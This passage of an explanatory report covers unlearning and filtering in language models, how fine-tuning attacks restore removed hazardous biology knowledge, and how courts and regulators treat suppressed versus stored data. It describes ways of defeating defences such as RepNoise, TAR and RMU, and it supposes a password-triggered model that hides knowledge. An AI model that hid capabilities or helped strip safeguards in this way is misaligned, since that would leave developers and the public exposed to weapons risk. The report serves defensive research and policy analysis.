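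Passing the test also doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some would not expose the others. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming either, because practice on one part of a skill helps with the rest. And it assumes that fine-tuning can expose what a model knows. Roger imagines a model that resists fine-tuning and reveals hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password. That model would pass the test with all the information still in its weights.

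### Teaching a released model the forbidden subject

Someone who wants help with a weapon won't care whether a model retained the necessary biology or learned it after release. For hazardous knowledge, the developer therefore has to worry about tamper resistance, which is how much further training the released model can undergo before it becomes useful to that person.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tests whether ordinary unlearning methods make a model harder to teach. The researchers began with a version of Qwen3.5-2B that knew about 180 of TOFU's invented authors and had never seen the other 20. They applied unlearning methods to a few facts about those 20 authors, then trained the model on different facts about the same authors, as an attacker might.

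They measured the outcome by extraction strength, which in unlearning research usually means the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. A score of 0.25 means that, on average, the model must see the first three-quarters of the answer before it can complete the rest. The attack raised the score from 0.112 to 0.326 with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU. A developer looking at RMU's very low score at release would have had little warning of how readily the model could learn.

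The model had never known these facts, so the figures measure new learning and are not evidence that NPO or RMU left knowledge in the weights. They do show that a method that lowers a model's score may do little to slow its later learning. As with stolen weights, this limitation matters far more for virology than for a phone number.

The proposed remedy, gradient sealing, tries to weaken the training signal itself. Many units in these models pass a number u through a function called SiLU:

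φ(u) = u · σ(u)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When training adjusts the weights that feed such a unit, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the slope of φ at u. The slope is about 0.93 at u = 1 but only about −0.03 at u = −5, so a unit with a very negative u hardly learns. The developer trains a throwaway copy of the model on some of the forbidden material to find the units that respond most. Then the developer returns to the original model and trains it to keep u far below zero in those units when the subject comes up, while also suppressing the forbidden answers and preserving ordinary performance.

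The table gives extraction strength, as a percentage, after an attacker has trained each model on facts about the 20 authors for five passes. The defender prepared with different facts about those authors in the third column, and with exactly the attacker's facts in the fourth.

| Model | No defence | Sealed using different facts | Sealed using the attacker's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
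| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

A developer can't know which facts an attacker will use, so the third column shows the realistic case. Sealing helped only modestly there, and it didn't protect the largest model. One reason may be that the units were far from fully sealed. In the smallest Qwen model, the average slope in the selected units fell by only about 24%.

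The same paper's results on hazardous biology look better. To simulate an attack, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B on biology papers. After 125 steps, the sealed model answered 34.1% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But ordinary RMU did almost as well, at 34.8%. RMU's score is hard to reconcile with the K-FADE experiments on the same model, in which 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text were enough to undo RMU. Most likely, the simulated attack was too weak. It used one small learning rate throughout, whereas a real attacker could try several and keep the best.

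Other defences have failed for this reason. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material, and regained full accuracy by trying many learning rates and lengths of training. Another defence, TAR, resisted ordinary fine-tuning but not LoRA, a technique that takes less compute and that most people use with open models. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

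Some unlearning fails even when nobody is trying to undo it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers, which are easy to retrain from scratch for comparison. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of the forgotten pictures. Further training on only the retained pictures raised this to nearly 100%, but a model that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same training. A company that fine-tunes an open language model for an innocent purpose could conceivably restore hazardous knowledge in the same way.

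### Leaving dual-use biology out

O'Brien and colleagues avoided having to remove knowledge from a model by filtering it out of the training data. They had a language model compile a list of about 6,000 technical terms from 24,453 papers on biology that might help with weapons. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the document was really about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, so filtering over 400 million documents took little compute.

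Several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage of training, when the data includes more high-quality and specialist text, and so kept some harmless documents that the strictest filter removed.

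Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers behind the benchmark, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the biology, so they resisted the attack only in the sense that they still scored noticeably below the baseline model at the end. Before the attack, circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, had seemed about as good as filtering. But models with circuit breaking alone returned to the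 baseline's level after a little training. Even training on Wikipedia text broke the defence, though the same text taught the filtered models no biology.

The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which would probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent for that long. The attacker's main difficulty is finding the right papers. The researchers had over 24,000 that experts had already selected, and they hope filtering will be resistant enough against people who lack such data. They don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good material. Casper and colleagues are more doubtful, and say it is unclear how much the need for data would hold an attacker back.

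The filter, the attack and the test also drew on the same collection of papers. That makes the attack unusually well targeted, but it also means the filter's designers knew exactly what to look for. A developer trying to exclude dangerous material that nobody has catalogued would miss more of it.

Filtering did little harm to general ability, even though the strictest filter discarded almost a tenth of the documents. Scores on common sense and reading comprehension barely changed, and some improved. The strictest filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam, but the weaker filter mostly avoided this. From these results, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. Their models were small, however, and were only moderately capable because they trained the baseline just long enough to get half of the WMDP biology questions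 right.

### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question twice, with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summary, but nearly as well as the baseline when they had it.

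This is a limited concern because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. As O'Brien and colleagues say, a model adds little if its user could have done the same search. The test also used short summaries that contained the answer, so it doesn't show that a model without the knowledge could work through many papers and plan an experiment from them.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, so combining it with filtering defended against more attacks than either did alone. But every combination failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary.

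Roger had also hoped that false facts might hide true ones. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs.

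Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering gives lasting protection when a developer excludes a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves a model ignorant of it but not particularly resistant to learning it. *DETER* adds resistance by suppressing the subject while the model is still learning everything else. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of the training text. They then used the most medical quarter of the removed text as examples of what the model should not learn.

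Training proceeds in the ordinary way for 50 steps, each of which lowers the model's prediction error on the permitted text. It then takes one step of gradient ascent, which raises the error on the medical text. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

w ← w − η · ∇L(permitted text)

w ← w + c · η · ∇L(medical text)

where w stands for the weights, η for the size of an ordinary step and c for the strength of the suppression, which was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

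To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each finished model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted how many tokens of fine-tuning the model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Token filtering removes medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The RMU column is for RMU applied after training to a model whose training documents had been filtered.

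| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to overcome suppression applied during training as to overcome document filtering alone. RMU, applied after training, added very little at any size. Suppression barely reduced general performance, though the model got somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

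The multiple is large, but the token counts are small. The largest model's protection failed after 2.09 million tokens, about the length of a few hundred research papers and 0.01% of its training data. Every method in the comparison failed before the attack ended. By the end, the suppressed model was no better protected on medical exam questions than the model with token filtering, though it was still better protected than the one with document filtering.

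These totals seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 305 million tokens. Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on their vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly. Learning to answer questions about their content takes longer. The models also differ in size and in what the filters removed, so a developer can't use either figure to estimate how many tokens a current open model would withstand.

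In one of the *DETER* experiments, a developer who looked only at the scores before release would have picked the wrong version of the model. The experiment tested changes to the optimiser, which keeps a running record of recent training steps to guide the next one. When the researchers let ordinary training and suppression share a record, the smallest model's error on medical text rose 23 times as much as when they kept the records separate. But nearly all of that extra error vanished in the first few steps of the attack, and the model was no more resistant. It was also far worse at biology.

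The advantage of suppression grew with model size, which is encouraging because most defences get no easier at scale. But the researchers changed the strength of suppression for the largest model, trained each model only once, and tested only models far smaller than current open ones. They also say their results for medicine may not apply to real hazards.

### Releasing a model for good

A fine-tuning provider can reapply an unlearning update after each customer's job, and the owner of a closed model can withdraw the model. A developer can't do either once it has published a model's weights. It can stop hosting the file, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies keep working and people can keep sharing them.

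The developer also has to defend against methods that don't exist yet. An open model that resists every known attack at release will face better attacks and cheaper computing for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Attackers may also be able to train it on answers from better models. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the same open model learned more about chemical weapons from a newer closed model's answers than from an older one's.

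Developers therefore need to test what a model could do after tampering, but few report having done so. OpenAI did this in 2025 by fine-tuning gpt-oss before release as an attacker might. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology results. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

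That decision is easier to understand in terms of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already get. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had scored about as well on the same questions, so withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from a determined attacker. But every developer can use this reasoning. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small marginal risks can add up to a large one even if no single decision looked dangerous.

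Open models have since become more capable. Zhang mentions DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, which scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which in January 2026 had the best results to date at searching and browsing the web. Testing has not clearly kept up. When Casper and colleagues published a paper in March 2026, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Most developers' technical reports included no tampering tests.

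Even good tests depend on assumptions about the attacker. Zhang wants developers to write these down in advance, covering the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Having to spend a hundred dollars on computing would not deter a terrorist group, but having to collect thousands of suitable papers and learn how to fine-tune a model on them might deter a lone amateur, at least until somebody else publishes the fine-tuned model.

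A developer can also learn from a gradual release. Casper and colleagues suggest giving access to a limited group first, or offering a fine-tuning API before publishing the weights. They add that the developer would usually not want to restrict the customers' training data, because the aim is to see how people would misuse the model if nobody controlled its use. The developer can still change its plans based on what it learns before publishing the weights.

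### What hosts can still do

Publishing the weights ends the developer's control, but most people use open models through somebody else's website. Companies that host open models can filter prompts and answers as a closed provider does. This protects against casual misuse and accidental disclosure on that service, but it doesn't stop someone who switches to a less careful host or runs the model at home.

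Sites that distribute model files, such as Hugging Face, can remove versions that people have altered for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues say that such platforms struggle to find these altered models among the enormous number they host. Testing each one is expensive, and a title or description may not show what a model can do. Existing statistical tests for whether two models derive from the same model might help a host find copies of one it has banned. Watermarks in the weights could also help if they survived further training.

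Hosts can also restrict the data an attacker would need. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack are available only to researchers who apply for access. Filtering protects a model only while the attacker lacks this material, so restricting access makes a filtered model more valuable. The restriction won't stop someone who is prepared to assemble a collection from public journals.

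### Acting before the weights are finished

Removal matters most for an open release because nothing else keeps users from the knowledge, yet unlearning applied to a finished model is least reliable there. A developer that plans to publish a model should therefore act before or during the original training. It should filter hazardous subjects out of the data and perhaps suppress them during training. The developer should also strip private phone numbers from the text before training rather than wait for their owners to complain.

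Many organisations can't filter the original training data, because they start from an open model that somebody else has already trained. But they may be able to remove what they added themselves. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model on patients' records and later wants to publish it, the invented birthdays offer some hope that unlearning would work, provided the hospital uses the right method and runs Deeb and Roger's test on the records. Repeating the fine-tuning from the original model without the records would be safer, and it costs far less than repeating the original training.

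Developers who control the whole process have another option. Roger suggests training a basic model without specialised knowledge, then adding that knowledge in the fields where people need it. A developer could publish the basic model and offer the version with virology knowledge only through an API. Biologists would be unable to run the full model on their own computers, but the public would get an open model that had never learned the dangerous parts.

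## What courts and regulators require

An output filter can satisfy one legal authority but not another. Authorities disagree about whether a model's weights contain the personal data or copyrighted works it learned. Authorities that think the weights do contain this material also disagree about whether the developer must remove it or may just keep it from users.

### Hiding as a form of erasure

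Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so courts and regulators have had to decide what qualifies.

The French regulator had fined Google for removing search results about people from only some of its sites. In *Google v CNIL*, decided in September 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google didn't have to remove the results worldwide. It had to remove them from its sites for every EU country and, where necessary, take measures to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through its other sites, or at least seriously discourage them. National authorities could still order worldwide removal in particular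 cases.

This is fairly weak suppression. The web page stays online, a search that doesn't use the person's name may still find it, and the court accepted measures that some users would get around. A developer who argues that a chatbot's filter deserves the same treatment is in a different position from Google. Google only links to a page that somebody else published, and the person can ask that publisher to delete it. If a model's weights contain the data, the developer put it there, and no one else can remove it.

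### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so it doesn't require developers to erase anything from an anonymous model. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the EDPB concluded that some models trained on personal data are anonymous and others aren't, and that regulators must decide case by case. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected regulators to reach different decisions as a result.

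The opinion does contain a test. Let E be the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model, and Q the likelihood that someone would obtain it by querying the model, whether or not they meant to. The model is anonymous only if

E ≈ 0 and Q ≈ 0

for every person whose data the developer used in training. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never pass, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

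An output filter lowers Q, but the EDPB notes that such measures may not lower E, which depends on direct access to the model. The developer always has that access and could turn off the filter and extract the data. This weakens the argument that a model behind a good filter doesn't hold the data in the legal sense. Regulators must also consider outsiders who might get the model without permission, so poor security could count against a developer even before a theft.

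A regulator may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways. Passing the tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. A developer that can't document its claim that a model is anonymous may breach its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted anything from the model.

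The Court of Justice has since given some support to the idea that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency had sent people's comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with the names replaced by codes. The court held that such data isn't necessarily personal data for every holder, because one may be able to identify the people and another may not. By the same reasoning, weights could be personal data for the developer but not for a company that stores an encrypted copy without the key. The case did not involve AI, so it is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to models.

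### Hamburg's contrary thesis

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so on this view storing a model isn't processing personal data. The commissioner doubted that extraction attacks were practical enough to change that conclusion.

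It follows that nobody has a right to erasure from the weights. People's rights apply instead to a service's inputs and outputs. If a chatbot gives out a woman's home address, its operator has to stop it from doing so, but no one has to change the model. The commissioner also concluded that unlawful training doesn't by itself make using the finished model unlawful. An open release would therefore be no harder to justify than a closed API, since each organisation that runs the model would be responsible for its own outputs.

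Later evidence has weakened the technical part of this argument. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a novel from a commercial model at little cost, which shows that breaking a text into tokens doesn't stop a model from storing it. However, a novel isn't personal data, and a passage that appears all over the web is easier to memorise than an address that appears once. The EDPB's opinion, adopted five months after the Hamburg paper, rejects the general claim but allows that a particular model might store no personal data.

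### What the CNIL accepts instead of retraining

The CNIL applies the EDPB's test in its guidance of January 2026, and says that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. People can therefore ask for erasure from the model, but the CNIL allows developers to take cost into account. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks for erasure from a large language model whose developer properly informs users about the public roles of such people. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
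- A model built for insurance companies reveals how much a customer received in settlement of a claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective solution. A developer normally has one month to answer a request and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. It may collect requests and handle them together when it next retrains, using filters until then. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can use filters permanently, provided it shows that they are effective and that users can't circumvent them.

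This standard is stricter than the one the Court of Justice set for Google, which only had to discourage people. If regulators took it literally, few filters would meet it, because skilled testers keep getting past them. But those tests mostly concerned dangerous subjects, and one known phone number is easier to block than every possible discussion of pathogens.

Filters meant to be temporary may also last longer than the CNIL expects. At the regulators' roundtable that Gray and Smith summarised, one expert pointed out that as a family of models matures, developers may update an existing base model instead of training a new one. A request deferred until the next full retraining could then take years to fulfil. The CNIL does warn developers that if unlearning improves, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

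Someone who asks for erasure may have to help find the data. The CNIL suggests that a developer could ask her for the prompts she thinks reveal it. If the developer can neither confirm nor rule out that the model memorised her data, it should tell her so. Her evidence can also mislead, because a chatbot that gives her address may have found it through a web search rather than memorised it.

A developer can manage all this when the model is behind a closed API. In a separate summary of its recommendations, the CNIL lists robust filters around a model among the ways to prevent the processing of personal data. It is harder when other people have copies of the model. The CNIL wants developers to supply updated models, to require users by contract to run only a current version where necessary, and to encourage people to delete old ones. A developer that relies on filters has to make sure that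 whoever runs the model applies them. That can work with a hospital under contract, but not with thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded the model.

The European Commission proposed a similar order of preference in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Under its draft, a developer that finds sensitive data, such as health details, in a model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent its disclosure to third parties. A filter at a closed API could meet this fallback requirement. Publishing the weights would probably breach it, because third parties would have the data.

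### California, and orders to delete whole models

Under a change to California's consumer privacy law that took effect in January 2025, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Information therefore does not stop being personal just because a developer turns it into weights. European regulators are still debating whether it does, among other questions.

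The wording may still leave room for suppression, because it refers to systems, and a system includes its filters. A provider could argue that if its filter never lets a phone number through, the system isn't capable of outputting the number. A regulator could reply that the model inside the system still is. State regulations on deletion favour the regulator, since they describe erasing information, making it unidentifiable or combining it into aggregate figures, but not hiding it. The provider's argument is much weaker after an open release, because the released model has no filter.

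California's deletion right is narrower than the European one. It covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the law excludes much publicly available information. A customer who typed her number into a chatbot whose developer later trained it on that number would have a good claim, but someone whose number the developer copied from a public web page might have none.

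Regulators sometimes require a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The following year it reached a similar settlement with the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In both cases the FTC objected to how the company had obtained the data and wanted to take away what the company had gained from it. Adding a filter would not meet that objection, and neither would unlearning if the company kept the rest of a model it should never have built.

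European regulators have this power too. The EDPB says they may fine a developer, restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. They can take into account whether the developer could retrain the model instead. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use, even if the training was unlawful.

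The FTC's cases involved small, specialised models that were cheap to replace. The same deletion order against a large language model would destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a European regulator would have to justify that as proportionate. The order would also achieve less if the model had been openly released, because it would reach the developer's copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

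### The Munich ruling against OpenAI

A German court has treated what a model's weights contain as copyright infringement in itself. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

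GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot questions such as what a named song's lyrics were, then asked for the chorus and verses. For GPT-4o, they used custom versions of the chatbot instructed to act as experts on song lyrics, with web search turned off. The answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data but argued that users could provoke almost any output. As evidence, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had obtained lyrics with simpler questions.

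German law defines a copy as a physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to human senses, directly or indirectly. LG München I found both elements:

1. The lyrics were fixed in the model because it could reproduce them. It didn't matter that the model stored them as probabilities, since an MP3 file also discards part of a recording and is still a copy. Nor did anyone have to point to the particular weights that held a song. The information in some JPEG images is scattered through the file too.
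2. People could perceive the lyrics indirectly, by using a chatbot and a screen.

The court added that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. By that standard, suppressing the text with filters, refusal training or shallow unlearning leaves the copy in place. Liu and colleagues' experiment with Murakami's novels would then be evidence that the models already contained copies of other authors' books. An internal model that no customer ever used could also infringe, because a copy doesn't have to be available to the public.

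OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data. It doesn't cover copies that remain in the finished model, because these serve no further analysis and harm the author's ability to sell the work. The court said that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't allow them to train on protected works.

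### Outputs and remedies in the OpenAI case

The court also found that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, but it applied a more lenient standard to them than to the weights, for which it in effect assumed the most capable attacker possible. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because simple questions had produced the lyrics. If a user deliberately provokes an output, responsibility may shift to the user. A filter that handles ordinary questions but fails against a skilled attacker might therefore be good enough for the outputs.

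An adequate output filter would still have to catch very short passages. The court protected a 25-word chorus and four lines of a verse totalling 15 words, even though the chatbot had invented the rest of its answer. Researchers who measure memorisation often ignore passages this short, and a filter with Ahmed and colleagues' 100-word threshold would have missed both.

The court prohibited OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its models or its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The company must also disclose its relevant revenue and pay damages, in an amount still to be determined. GEMA can enforce the two prohibitions during the appeal if it provides security of €200,000 for each.

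OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The court refused, pointing out that GEMA had sent a warning letter more than a year earlier. OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months, so it could have trained one by then. The CNIL, by contrast, treats the cost of retraining as a reason to accept less. The refusal also weakens the common assumption that no authority would expect a developer to retrain a large model over a few works. But the court didn't order OpenAI to retrain or to destroy anything. It noted that the company could also buy a licence, which would make both suppression and removal unnecessary.

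The ruling may not last. The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and the court acknowledged that no higher court had settled the question. Legal scholars also disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites one who finds its treatment of the model as a copy convincing at its core, and another who objects that the parameters don't represent any particular work.

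Both sides had suggested referring questions to the Court of Justice, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, but the Munich judges decided the case without doing so. A Hungarian court did refer questions in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), which concerns a chatbot that reproduced parts of a publisher's news articles. One of them is whether training a model involves making copies. An answer from the Court of Justice would bind courts throughout the EU, including those in Munich.

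### Suno, and where the model is stored

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service generates music. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing six songs in a model in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures". It also prohibited Suno from making the songs available to the public in Germany by offering such a model, and from copying them in the United States for training.

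GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style of music, but no melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and only four times for "Mambo No. 5". The service makes two recordings per prompt, so they had up to 352 versions of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and they submitted the one that showed the infringement most clearly. A developer therefore can't count on a court to overlook a copy just because the service rarely produces it.

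Suno said it had introduced safeguards. GEMA replied that these came after the lawsuit and only stopped the model from reproducing songs, without removing what it had memorised. This was GEMA's argument, not a finding, but the order's prohibition on storage is consistent with it. Suno would still breach that prohibition even with a perfect output filter.

The prohibition on training also goes beyond the weights. Suno copied the songs from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloading. The court applied American law to this copying and concluded that it wasn't fair use, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). Removing the songs from the model would not undo that infringement.

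The order against storage applies only in Germany, where Suno's model ran on an outside company's servers so that German users would get quick responses. A provider with a closed API could in principle comply with that order by serving German users from computers abroad. It would still have to keep the songs out of its outputs, and it might face a similar claim elsewhere in the EU, since copyright law there comes from the same directive. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't have this option, because anyone in Germany can download them and make a new copy there.

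The deadline for an appeal hadn't passed when The Freelance published *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* on 7 September 2026, and the article's author expected Suno to appeal.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the ruling against OpenAI, the High Court in London reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, objected to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on its pictures. It dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question, which gave Getty what it could have hoped to win on that claim.

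The remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available for download in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one, because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. Stability had copied the pictures while developing the model, but she held that this didn't make the model an infringing copy. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

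The Freelance says the Munich court directly contradicted the English ruling. The two courts differ in tone, but they also had different evidence. GEMA proved that the models could reproduce particular songs, whereas Getty's case about the weights didn't depend on showing that the model had memorised particular pictures. An English court that saw a model reproduce a whole chapter of a novel might well decide that the model stored the work. The English ruling is therefore good authority that training on a work doesn't by itself make the weights a copy, but it doesn't establish that weights can never be one.

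Getty Images v Stability AI is the only one of these European copyright rulings that deals with downloaded weights. Stability won that part of the case without removing anything from the weights, and its filters had no bearing on the outcome.

### Filters in American courts

Output filters have counted for more in the United States. In *Concord v Anthropic*, music publishers complained that Claude had reproduced their song lyrics, much as GEMA complained about ChatGPT. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers found that the guardrails had failed, they could notify Anthropic, which would have to investigate and respond.

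The agreement resolved only the publishers' request for a temporary order about outputs. It didn't establish that guardrails are legally sufficient, and the publishers continued to argue that Anthropic shouldn't have trained on the lyrics. In March 2025 the judge refused to prohibit such training while the case continued, partly because the publishers hadn't shown irreparable harm. Still, within a year, one group of rights holders that had complained about chatbots reciting song lyrics had accepted better filters for the time being, and another had won a prohibition on the copy in the weights.

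Much of the difference comes from fair use, a flexible defence under which American courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying, its extent and its effect on the market. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed that Claude's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that training on the books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them, and that the authors would have had a different case if the outputs had infringed. On this reasoning, a copy in the weights can be lawful, and filtering the model's outputs strengthens the defence.

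Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the rest of that case, which concerned pirated books it had kept in a central library. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files, but not to destroy or change its models.

In a draft report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that the weights of a model that has memorised protected works may well be copies of those works. But it also said that effective limits on the model's outputs can strengthen the case for fair use.

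It is less clear how American courts would treat an open model without filters. *Kadrey v Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, concerned Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Judge Vince Chhabria found that Llama reproduced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, even when given prompts designed to extract training data. Meta won, mainly because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Liu and colleagues later extracted far longer passages from a base version of Llama, though not necessarily from the plaintiffs' books. If a plaintiff presented evidence like that, the developer of an open model could hardly rely on a filter in its defense, because users don't have to run it.

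### Whether suppression would satisfy each authority

The table assumes that the model has memorised the material and that the filter works against ordinary users.

| Authority | Closed API | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice, on search results | Probably yes, if the comparison with a search engine holds | The comparison fails, because the developer no longer controls the results |
| EDPB | Not enough to make the model anonymous, but may help to justify using it | No. Filters don't prevent direct extraction |
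| CNIL | Yes, if retraining is disproportionate and users can't circumvent the filter | Only if everyone who runs the model applies the filter |
| Hamburg commissioner | Yes | Yes, with each operator responsible for its own outputs |
| California | Arguable | Probably not |
| FTC deletion orders | No | No, and deletion wouldn't reach the downloads |
| LG München I | Yes for the outputs, no for the copy in the weights | No |
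| High Court in London | Yes for the outputs. The weights remain open to challenge if they store the work | Uncertain. Stability won because its model stored no copies |
| US federal trial courts | Probably, where the training itself was fair use | Uncertain, and dependent on what the model reproduces without a filter |

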